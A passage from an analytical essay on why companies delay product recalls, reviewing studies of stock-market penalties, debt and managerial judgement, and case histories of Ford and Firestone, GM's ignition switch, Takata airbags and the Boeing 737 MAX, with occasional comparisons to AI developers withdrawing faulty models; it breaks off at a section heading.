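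Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, gives an example from August 2017, when Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves and, within days, Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses. Companies seldom discover and investigate a defect in a few days, so Honda and Chrysler had probably done most of that work before Ford's recall. But recalls can also cluster when no company has delayed one. Two carmakers may buy the same faulty part from one supplier, or a rival's recall may prompt engineers to check their own designs. A Hawkes process can show that one recall tends to follow another, but not why it does.

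Kini and colleagues found that rivals' shares fell slightly after a recall, and fell more when the recalling firm's shares did. Investors apparently expected stricter regulation of the whole industry, or expected buyers to distrust the whole type of product, and thought this would hurt rivals more than any sales they picked up would help. Important suppliers' shares fell further, by 1.23% on average.

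Followers may therefore suffer a smaller penalty partly because investors already marked down their shares when the leader announced its recall. In that case, waiting would save a follower little. The two-firm example in the previous section assumed that a company withdrawing alone loses customers to its rival. When an ordinary manufacturer recalls a product, investors seem to expect its rival to suffer too. This might not be true of AI companies if their customers can switch within minutes.

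Mukherjee and colleagues suggested requiring firms to report the date they became aware of a defect, as an inexpensive way to discourage them from waiting for one another to issue recalls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this of drug and medical device manufacturers, so it can measure how long each recall took. Roddel reports that NHTSA had no such requirement. Having to report the date would make it harder for a carmaker to pass off a delayed recall as a prompt one.

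### Debt, share ownership and delay

Debt, as well as rivals, can affect when a company announces a recall. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers delayed large safety recalls until they had refinanced long-term debt that was about to mature. A company that has to borrow wants to do so before lenders hear bad news about it.

Heavily indebted firms may be slower to recall products for other reasons, such as worse engineering. To reduce this problem, Xie used debt that companies had issued long before, with repayment dates already fixed. Those dates had nothing to do with when defects appeared, so a link between the two is hard to explain except as a choice about timing. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in firms that faced the pressure with changes in firms that did not, gave the same result. Xie also found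 that NHTSA did not time its investigations around companies' debts. Carmakers' own accounts of events to NHTSA also fitted the pattern.

This suggests the pressure to delay a recall may vary from month to month. A firm that could afford a recall in June might delay one in March because it is negotiating a loan. AI companies that are raising capital or preparing a stock market listing could face the same pressure.

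A chief executive's financial stake in the company may also affect recall decisions. A study of 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 listed companies from 2002 to 2015 found that companies whose chief executives owned more of the stock recalled devices more slowly, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University. The difference was larger for severe defects. Executives can delay recalls because the FDA relies on companies to start them, as the University of Illinois notes in its account of the study.

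Economists often recommend that managers own shares so that their interests match those of shareholders. Here, share ownership seems to have lengthened delays that hurt patients and eventually shareholders, since the same study found that slower recalls led to larger falls in the share price. An executive might still choose to wait if there was a fair chance that the defect would never be discovered. The pattern does not prove that ownership caused the delays, because founders who keep large stakes may run their companies differently in other ways.

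### Whether speed and candour pay

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) found that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles with more severe problems, even though a prompt recall should be worth more to the public when a defect is more dangerous. *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017) gives two explanations from Jayachandran. The first is that nobody wants to admit a serious fault, so information moves slowly inside the company. The second is that serious faults take more investigation, because engineers must find the cause and make sure that the repair removes it.

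The second explanation would make much of the delay reasonable, but the result alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. It is, however, consistent with the theory that a firm planning to delay will investigate less when the defect is likely to be serious. Eilert and colleagues also found that brands with better reputations recalled faulty cars faster and did more to compensate owners.

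Jayachandran and colleagues found no significant share price reaction to recalls on average, but the longer a company took to issue a recall, the further its shares fell. Jayachandran concluded that a firm should recall as soon as it knows the problem is real.

Other researchers have asked whether investors reward firms that recall a product before anyone is hurt. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that firms lost more value after *proactive* recalls, made before injuries are reported or a regulator demands action, than after *passive* ones, made late or under pressure. In China, however, Zhao and colleagues (2013) found that share prices fell further after passive recalls.

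Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018), in *Product recalls*, compared the two strategies using 296 recall announcements from several industries and countries over ten years. They found no reliable difference between them, although a proactive recall sometimes raised the share price. The industry and the degree of danger mattered more. Carmakers and drug companies, which face strict regulation, suffered significant losses.

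The result from Chen and colleagues has at least two explanations. Investors know less about a defect than the company does, so a recall that nobody demanded may convince them that the fault is worse than they had thought. In that case, candour has a real cost. Alternatively, the passive firm's shares may have fallen by as much before it announced a recall, when newspapers reported the injuries. If so, the announcement-day figures understate the cost of the passive strategy for the same reason that they understated the cost of the expected recall in the $500 million example.

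Eilert and colleagues' result is consistent with either explanation, because investors might punish delay and also read an unprompted recall as bad news. A firm that acts before any injury can still be slow if it has known about the fault for a year, and a firm can also act quickly after the first injury report.

Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) studied 528 US toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, and strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* summarises their results. In 62% of cases the firm acted before anyone reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the toy first went on sale, 150 days later than recalls that followed an accident. Recalls for design flaws took about 130 days longer than those for manufacturing faults, and toy companies were much slower than the retailers that sold their products.

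Hora and colleagues suggested that firms might be delaying preventive recalls to protect their market value. But they measured the delay from the first sale, not from the day the firm learned of the fault. A company learns at once from an accident that something is wrong, whereas a firm without one has to find the fault through its own inspections, which could easily take five months longer. The longer delay for design flaws is similarly ambiguous. Companies may be reluctant to admit a flaw for which only they are to blame, but design flaws are also harder to trace than a bad batch of paint.

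Outside attention seems to encourage recalls. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls but not those a regulator required. Negative reports had a stronger effect, and the influence appeared only when the defect was severe. Once reporters have described a danger, a recall reveals less new information, so the firm loses less by announcing one.

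### How managers judge an uncertain defect

Experiments can test how managers decide on recalls, which can't be learned from share prices. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, ran an experiment with 167 managers at a Fortune 500 medical device company. They varied whether a doctor could spot the defect before using the device and whether the manager understood its root cause. They measured how likely the manager was to recall the product, and repeated the experiment with 614 people recruited online.

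Managers were less likely to recall a device if a doctor could detect the defect. A further experiment with 372 online participants helped to explain why. Participants thought a detectable defect would do less harm to patients, in effect counting on doctors to throw away the faulty devices. They also thought a recall would cost more relative to its benefit, but the expected harm influenced them more.

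Managers were more likely to recall once they understood the root cause. The online participants' answers suggest that this was because they expected the recall to cost less. A company that knows the cause can presumably limit a recall to the affected units and repair them once. Shah, one of the researchers, said that most of the managers were technically minded and wanted to know why a fault had occurred before taking an expensive step. Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018) points out that the FDA does not require companies to wait until they know the cause.

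A firm that is certain its product is faulty can therefore still delay a recall because it cannot tell how large the recall would have to be. In the inequality from the previous section, doubt about whether a fault is real lowers the expected harm (the left side), and ignorance of the cause raises the cost of acting (the right side).

This problem is especially hard for AI companies. Engineers can take a failed device apart, but the developer of a large language model may never learn exactly why it misbehaves, so a manager who insists on knowing the cause could wait indefinitely. Rolling back to a version without the fault works even if no one understands the cause.

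As in the detectability result, AI developers might leave a model in service because they expect users to notice its mistakes. That expectation is more reasonable for broken code, which visibly fails, than for flattery or bad medical advice, which users may mistake for good answers.

Ball and colleagues also measured *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to think again before accepting a quick, intuitive answer. More reflective managers recalled fewer products. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers' explanation is that reflective people look for more information before deciding. The judgements of more intuitive managers varied with their gender, their work experience and how they saw the company's relationship with the FDA. A company that put its most reflective managers in charge of recalls might therefore decide more slowly, which would help when the alarm was false but be dangerous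 if the product was actually unsafe.

These differences between managers matter because companies make nearly all medical recalls voluntarily, as Ball notes in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*. The experiments are limited, however, because the managers all worked for one company and the online participants had no experience of the job. Nobody's bonus or sales depended on the answer, so the experiments can isolate how people reason about a defect but leave out the commercial pressure that the share price studies try to measure.

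### Faults and dates that researchers cannot see

Almost all of this evidence comes from products that a company eventually recalled, which makes delay look less profitable than it is. Suppose ten companies each discover a defect and keep quiet. Six of the defects never come to light, and the other four companies recall late and lose more than they would have by acting early. A database of recalls would include only those four, so a researcher using it would conclude that delay is unprofitable. The finding that slower recalls bring larger losses is open to this objection for both cars and medical devices.

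Recalls that should have happened but didn't are hard to count, though some researchers have tried. Geng and Shi (2024) used text analysis to study China's car market in *Do multinationals discriminate?* and concluded that manufacturers there recalled too few vehicles. According to Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), earlier US studies that used official investigation records looked only at cases that led to a recall. Some US defects became too old for the government to make companies correct them. Bromiley and Marcus cite government audits from the 1980s that found investigations postponed by up to seven years, when the time limit for requiring a correction was eight years.

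Researchers also rarely know when the company first learned of the fault. Hora and colleagues measured the time to recall from the first sale. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, started from the first report of a suspected failure. That is closer to the date of discovery, but engineers may have suspected a fault before anyone reported one. Gao, Xie and colleagues, who studied how companies adjust their advertising before a recall, note that firms often anticipate a recall months or years before announcing it. The FDA collects the dates when companies became aware of a problem, but the companies supply those dates and have a reason to choose late ones.

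More accurate dates would not settle which delays were wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Toyota's recalls over unintended acceleration, a case associated with 37 deaths, as an example of harmful delay. Another paper, by George Ball and colleagues, cites the same recalls, which covered almost ten million vehicles, as possibly unnecessary, though Ball also co-wrote the first paper.

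## Delayed car recalls at GM, Takata, and Ford and Firestone

In three notorious US cases, prosecutors, regulators and victims' lawyers uncovered internal documents that help show what the companies knew and when. The cases concerned Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, ignition switches in General Motors (GM) cars, and airbag inflators from the Japanese company Takata. The Firestone case reached a crisis first and led Congress to require earlier reporting of possible defects, so the other two also help show how well reporting duties work.

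### Ford and Firestone, 1999 to 2001

In the 1990s Ford fitted Firestone tyres to the Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. The tread and outer steel belt of some of these tyres peeled off at speed, and the vehicle could then roll over. Ford began replacing the tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia and nearby countries in August 1999, and later in Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela, but it did not tell American owners.

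A Ford employee wrote in a March 1999 memo that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about the Saudi plan, partly because the companies might have to notify the US Department of Transportation. The memo is good evidence that Firestone's lawyers wanted to avoid the regulator's attention, but it is an inference that Ford kept quiet in the United States for the same reason. Ford blamed the foreign failures on hot roads, high speeds and underinflated tyres, which would have made those failures a poor guide to what would happen in the United States.

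In 1998 a researcher at the American insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 tread failures, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on fatal crashes. On 9 August 2000 Ford and Firestone announced a recall of about 14.4 million tyres, according to NHTSA's *Firestone Tire Recall*. Firestone estimated that 6.5 million of them were still in use.

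Firestone limited its recall of Wilderness AT tyres, one of the models involved, to those made at its factory in Decatur, Illinois. In December 2000 a Ford engineering director testified that the 15-inch Wilderness AT coped poorly with variations in pressure, load and speed, according to Public Citizen's *Ford, Firestone Officials Took Narrow View When Recalling Tires*. This suggests the design was weak, whichever factory made the tyre. In May 2001 Ford began replacing a further 13 million Wilderness AT tyres, at a cost of about $3 billion.

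Firestone's December 2000 report blamed the Explorer's design and Ford's advice to inflate the tyres to only 26 pounds per square inch, as well as manufacturing problems at its own Decatur factory. CBS News' *All-Out War* reported that Firestone later asked NHTSA to investigate the Explorer. An engineer at Ohio State University had found that some Explorers became hard to control after a left rear tyre lost its tread.

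Ford and Firestone were partly explaining different events. A weak tyre could explain why the tread came off, and poor handling could explain why the driver then rolled over instead of pulling onto the shoulder. In October 2001 NHTSA made an initial finding that certain Wilderness AT tyres made before May 1998 were defective. According to WardsAuto, it found no basis for Firestone's claim about the Explorer's handling, though Firestone's chief executive disputed the findings. Each company stood to save money if the other was at fault, so NHTSA's conclusion deserves more weight than either's.

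WardsAuto also reports that Firestone had changed the tyre's design before the recall. If Firestone did so because it knew that treads were separating, it understood the danger well before it acted. But manufacturers change designs for many reasons, and the change alone doesn't show Firestone's. NHTSA's count of deaths rose from 148 around the start of 2001 to 271 by that October.

### The reporting duties of the TREAD Act

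Congress responded within three months of the recall with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law in November 2000. The act requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA within five working days when they begin a safety campaign abroad on a product they also sell in the United States. They must also regularly send the agency data on deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims and complaints, so that it can spot a defect before the company admits one. The act raised the maximum fine for a series of related violations from under $1 million to $15 million.

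If the rule on foreign campaigns had been in force in August 1999, NHTSA would have learned of the Saudi replacements about nine months before it opened its investigation. The agency might still not have acted, given how it treated State Farm's warning.

An older rule requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. Because the deadline runs from the company's own decision, a company that delays deciding can argue that the five days have not begun. GM's handling of its ignition switch shows how much this matters.

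### GM's ignition switch as a customer satisfaction problem

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) reproduces a statement of facts that GM admitted to settle a criminal case. GM's design required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from "Run" to "Accessory". In 2001 and early 2002, the supplier's tests showed that the ignition switch turned too easily. Fixing it could have raised costs, delayed production and put pressure on other parts of the switch. The engineer in charge, who wrote that he was tired of the "switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on. GM sold the first cars with the switch in 2002.

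A knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine of a moving car. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash. An Ion driver died in July 2004 after her airbags failed to inflate.

In November 2004 GM engineers opened an inquiry into changing the switch or the key. They closed it four months later because none of the fixes offered "an acceptable business case". One of the rejected fixes, a new key head, would have prevented many of the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's performance manager objected that losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that cost should not matter, but colleagues who saw no safety issue overruled him.

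*Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) reports that GM engineers had classed stalling as a "customer satisfaction" problem because they mistakenly believed people could still steer a stalled car. They also did not realise that turning the key disabled the airbags, although some GM employees had understood the connection by 2001. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate the delay. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that engineers debated cost because they did not understand that they were dealing with a safety defect. In the earlier inequality, they had set the harm close to zero, so even a one-dollar repair looked too expensive.

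At that price, new keys for all 1.37 million cars in GM's first two recalls would have cost less than $1.4 million. GM eventually paid more than $1.5 billion in penalties and settlements. Nobody in 2005 could have known the final bill, and the new key would not have prevented every shutoff, but the comparison shows how much depended on the initial classification.

In February 2005, GM told dealers to advise customers to take unneeded items off their key rings. Valukas (2014) notes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that the notice did not go to consumers. That June, after a press report, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could turn the car off. GM publicly acknowledged the problem but told a newspaper it did not consider this a safety issue.

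The bulletin that GM sent dealers in December 2005 left out the word "stall", so dealers who searched for that word could not find the bulletin. Valukas, quoted in CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), explained that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it might suggest the need for a recall. GM later admitted that a senior manager had kept the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The bulletin offered a plastic insert for the key, but only about 430 customers had received one by 2014, or roughly one for every 3,200 cars in the first two recalls.

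In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the ignition switch authorised a stronger one for new cars but, against GM's normal practice, kept the same part number. Investigators later noticed fewer airbag failures in cars built after 2006 but could not explain the difference, because the switches were identical on paper. In 2012 an investigator asked the engineer about changes to the switch, and he said there had been none of relevance. Valukas concluded that the unchanged number concealed the repair. This effect is well documented, but the engineer's reason for keeping the number is less clear. GM's files did contain a record of the stronger switch, which one engineer had noted in March 2007, so a better search would have found it.

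In 2007, before GM made the connection, a police officer in Wisconsin and researchers at Indiana University both linked the ignition switch to an airbag failure in a crash that killed two teenagers. NHTSA questioned GM about airbag failures that year, but GM's investigators did not follow up. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. It still did not recall cars for the switch, which also caused a loss of power steering.

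### Twenty months outside GM's recall process

GM engineers visited a salvage yard in the spring of 2012 and noticed that a Cobalt's key turned too easily. They bought fishing scales from a nearby tackle shop to measure the force, and tests with proper equipment confirmed the finding in May. By then some managers and lawyers knew that the switch could disable airbags, so GM should have reported the defect under NHTSA's five-day rule. It took about 20 months to do so.

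GM managers kept the matter out of the formal recall process and discussed it in "offline" meetings. GM admitted that some of them wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why newer cars were unaffected. Prosecutors alleged in the criminal charge that the managers also feared harm to GM's business, but the statement of facts that GM admitted does not mention that fear.

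In December 2013 the director of GM's recall process argued against announcing an ignition switch defect that the company could not yet repair. The news would have frightened owners, but GM could have told them, at little cost, to drive with nothing else attached to the key. Meanwhile, its dealers sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch, and GM certified that the ignitions had passed inspection.

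A lawsuit by a victim's family ended the delay. At a deposition in April 2013, the family's lawyer showed the switch engineer X-ray photographs of an old switch and a newer one whose internal parts visibly differed. GM settled the case for $5 million that August. In October the supplier provided documents proving the 2006 change, and GM started the formal recall process in November. It announced the recall on 7 February 2014, at first for 619,122 cars. Two extensions brought the US total to 2,190,934, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014).

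GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the ignition switch may have stopped a frontal airbag from inflating. On the day of the 2015 settlement, Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths, and AP's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* reported at least 169. GM forfeited $900 million to the government and agreed to spend $575 million on civil lawsuits. Prosecutors charged no individuals that day.

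People who studied the same record disagreed about how far cost explained the delay. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* describes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, telling staff that Valukas had found no cover-up and no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, Christy Goldsmith Romero, the inspector general for the government's bailout programme, said GM had rejected the better key because of its cost. Both claims are consistent with the record from 2005, since the engineers rejected the key partly over its cost but did not think they were compromising safety.

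The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges and left out evidence that senior managers considered stalling a safety defect. Valukas had access to more than 41 million documents and over 230 witnesses, but GM was paying him, and his law firm went on to represent GM in the settlement with prosecutors. GM's admissions in that settlement are stronger evidence, because it had reason to concede as little as possible. They support the view that GM was confused about the defect for most of the years before 2012, although the wording of the 2005 bulletin was deliberate, and that it concealed the defect from 2012 onwards.

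### Whether reporting duties shortened delays

NHTSA began receiving this early data from tyre makers in December 2003, and the U.S. Department of Transportation credits it with contributing to a 2004 recall of some Firestone Steeltex tyres. This is only one recall, and the agency does not estimate how much sooner it happened because of the data.

GM's reports did not have the same effect. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, GM reported 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models to NHTSA up to 2013. These claims cover crashes of every kind, and any popular car produces many, so NHTSA could have detected a defect from the total only by comparing it with totals for similar cars. But NHTSA also had specific evidence in the Wisconsin police report. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives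 Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014), congressional staff concluded that NHTSA had failed to explore the link in that report and could have identified a possible defect as early as 2007.

The duties also depend on companies to report fully. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million for failing to report 1,729 death and injury claims over eleven years, some of them involving Takata airbags.

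GM told NHTSA in November 2013 that its average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 in 2012. Even if those figures are right, the TREAD duties cannot explain the improvement, because they were already in force in 2008. The average also included only recalls that had already happened. It therefore left out the ignition switch, which GM had been formally investigating for about 800 days but had not yet recalled.

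Penalties were small compared with GM's sales. GM paid NHTSA's maximum fine, which had risen to $35 million by 2014. In the hearing transcript *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2016), one member of Congress called the fine a slap on the wrist for a company with more than $150 billion in revenue. The fine equaled about two hours of that revenue. Breaking the five-day rule was not itself a crime, so prosecutors had to charge GM with concealing facts from a regulator and with wire fraud.

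Under its settlement with NHTSA, GM may no longer postpone a recall decision because it has not found a remedy or the precise cause of a defect. The settlement does not bind other carmakers. The medical device managers in Ball and colleagues' experiment also preferred to know the cause of a defect before deciding on a recall.

### Takata's airbag inflators

Takata began making airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, an explosive compound, in the late 1990s. Years of heat and humidity can degrade the compound until it burns too fast and bursts the inflator's metal case, firing fragments at the car's occupants. FenderBender's *Takata, U.S. Justice Department announce $1 billion plea* reports that by 2000 the company knew some inflators did not meet carmakers' specifications.

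Takata's executives falsified evidence of a fault, whereas GM's early engineers had misunderstood one. Takata admitted in its guilty plea that it gave carmakers false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the deception continued after its airbag inflators had begun to kill people.

The documents are also clearer about motive. Takata sent the false reports to persuade carmakers to buy the inflators, and it sold more than $1 billion of them, according to Fortune (2017). A prosecutor also said that Takata put "profits and production schedules ahead of safety", which is a judgement about its priorities. People who falsified data in 2000 knew that the inflators failed their specifications but may not have foreseen that drivers would die years later, an excuse that executives who carried on after the first deaths cannot have.

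Recalls of cars with Takata airbags began small and spread slowly. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in the United States in November 2008, and the first known US death followed in May 2009. Takata attributed the ruptures to mistakes at particular factories in particular periods, so each recall covered only a limited batch. In April 2013 Honda, Toyota, Nissan and Mazda recalled 3.4 million vehicles worldwide. From June 2014 carmakers recalled cars in humid places such as Florida, Puerto Rico and Hawaii, but not the same models elsewhere. NHTSA called for a national recall of driver-side airbags that November. Takata refused in December but agreed in May 2015, when the US recall grew to nearly 34 million vehicles.

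The regional recalls had a sound technical argument behind them, because humidity speeds up the damage and it makes sense to send scarce replacements first to the places with the greatest danger. But cars move between states, and the inflators in drier places were also ageing. The regional limits also relied on test results from the company that had falsified earlier tests.

Carmakers relied on Takata for replacement parts as well as the originals. It made about a fifth of the world's airbags, and its few competitors needed time to design inflators that would fit. Some owners waited months for a repair, and others received a new Takata inflator of the same type that would also need replacing later. This dependence gave carmakers a reason to accept Takata's narrow explanations, although the plea agreement treats the carmakers as victims of its fraud. A company can be willing to recall a product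 and still lack a safe substitute, and a business that relies on a single AI model could face the same problem.

Takata agreed in January 2017 to pay a $25 million fine, $125 million to victims and $850 million to carmakers, according to JURIST's *Japan Takata company pleads guilty, agrees to pay $1 billion fine* (2017). Gardner Business Media's *U.S. Confirms $1 Billion Takata Airbag Settlement* reports that nineteen carmakers were then recalling about 70 million inflators in the United States. The $850 million came to about $12 for each of those inflators. Takata filed for bankruptcy that June. At the time of the plea, Gardner Business Media counted 11 deaths and JURIST at least 16. By 2025, NHTSA had confirmed 28 in the United States alone.

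### Comparing the three delays

| | Ford and Firestone | GM | Takata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early knowledge | Ford replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia in August 1999 | Tests showed a weak switch in 2001; staff tied it to airbag failures in spring 2012 | Managers knew of substandard inflators by 2000 |
| Partial measure | Replacements abroad, then a recall limited mainly to certain tyres | Advice about key rings and about 430 key inserts | Recalls by batch, then by region |
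| Broad US recall | August 2000 | February and March 2014 | May 2015 |
| What ended the delay | News reports and an NHTSA investigation | A victim's lawyer, who exposed the changed part | Deaths and pressure from NHTSA |
| Documented about motive | Firestone's lawyers worried about having to notify the US government | Engineers rejected repairs partly over cost; a manager avoided the word "stall" because of NHTSA | Takata falsified data to sell inflators |
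| Inferred about motive | Ford kept quiet at home to avoid a US recall | Managers delayed after 2012 to protect the business | Executives knowingly accepted the risk of deaths |
| Confusion or concealment | Disputed | Mostly confusion, then concealment | Concealment throughout |

The length of each delay depends on the starting date. GM's recall came 20 months after its staff understood the danger to airbags, but almost nine years after its engineers turned down the one-dollar key. The longer figure is closer to what customers experienced, though it is less fair to the people who ran GM's recall process in 2012.

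Each company first took a partial measure that did not protect most of the people at risk. A partial repair is easiest to defend when the company warns users about the remaining danger and checks whether the repair is working. GM did neither with its key inserts. It could have noticed within months that hardly any customers were receiving them, and its engineers had already found that a better key would cost less than a dollar.

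## Boeing and the grounding of the 737 MAX

Competition played a much larger part in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX than in the delayed car recalls, where the documents show little influence from rival manufacturers. Two of the airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Pressure from a rival's new aircraft had led Boeing to update an old design, and Boeing then tried to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots. Both decisions made it harder for the company to admit, after the first crash, that a piece of software was dangerous.

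Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and test results in it are therefore better evidence than its judgements of Boeing managers' priorities.

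### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, an update of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, was not worried. In January 2011 he told employees that Boeing probably would not put new engines on its competing model, the 737, which dated from the 1960s, and would more likely build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

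American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years when its chief executive warned Boeing in spring 2011 that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family, half of them the re-engined neo version. It also committed to 100 existing 737s and 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched that version, the 737 MAX, the following month, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines.

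The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Fitting new engines was also quicker, and Boeing feared losing more customers while it designed a new aircraft. The choice was not reckless in itself, since Airbus had done the same with the A320. The danger came from a side effect of the engines and how Boeing dealt with it.

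### What MCAS did and why it used one sensor

The 737 sits low, and the engines on the previous version cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. When the nose was already pointing steeply upwards, their thrust could push it up further, which might make the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column's resistance was also less smooth than the rules required. To address these problems, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

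MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down for up to ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their controls, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it from restarting, they had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two other switches.

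Boeing accepted a single sensor because it treated the pilots as the backup. In November 2018, one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the design did not depend on one part, because the software and a trained pilot together made up the system. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the fault within four seconds and follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. If crews always did so, a second sensor would add little.

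Boeing had reasons to doubt that MCAS was safe. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. When a colleague asked in 2016 what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong, another engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either fatal flight. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

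### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots who flew earlier 737s to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing made this a central aim of the programme. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Avoiding this training also helped Boeing compete with Airbus, because an airline that replaced 737s with A320neos would have to retrain its pilots.

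In 2013 Boeing staff tried to keep MCAS from being classed as a new function, because that would have raised costs, brought more scrutiny and possibly required more training. In March 2016 senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Most pilots first heard of MCAS after it had caused a crash.

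The FAA relies on some Boeing employees to check the company's work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of more than 520 of these employees, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress that competitive pressure never took priority over safety, but he did not explain the survey result.

### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew with a faulty replacement sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down, and the crew recovered only after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them how to cut power to the stabilizer motor. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention this. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

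| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings and refers pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure |
| 7 November | The FAA makes similar instructions compulsory in an emergency directive |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines, many of which have asked for details |
| 27 November | Boeing tells American's pilots that a software repair may take about six weeks |
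| 3 December | FAA staff estimate how many more crashes the unrepaired software would cause |
| 14 February 2019 | FAA officials describe the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off" |
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the aircraft |

Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the name from the draft directive. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar term could confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to follow the stabiliser procedure quickly. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling Congress that a faulty sensor produced different signs from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots who did not understand MCAS would take longer to identify the problem. The FAA's explanation might justify a short checklist,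 but the agency could still have told airlines about MCAS separately.

Every MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. Its bulletin disclosed the fault only indirectly, in a bracketed note that the alert applied only to aircraft with an optional display.

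After the crash, Boeing kept the MAX in service, told pilots how to cope and worked on new software, much as an AI company might patch a model while leaving it in use. The plan depended on a quick repair, but the FAA soon expected to wait until July 2019 for it, and did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. Some of that time went on fixing problems found during the grounding, including flight computers that failed to start and a fault unrelated to MCAS that could also send the stabiliser out of control.

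### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

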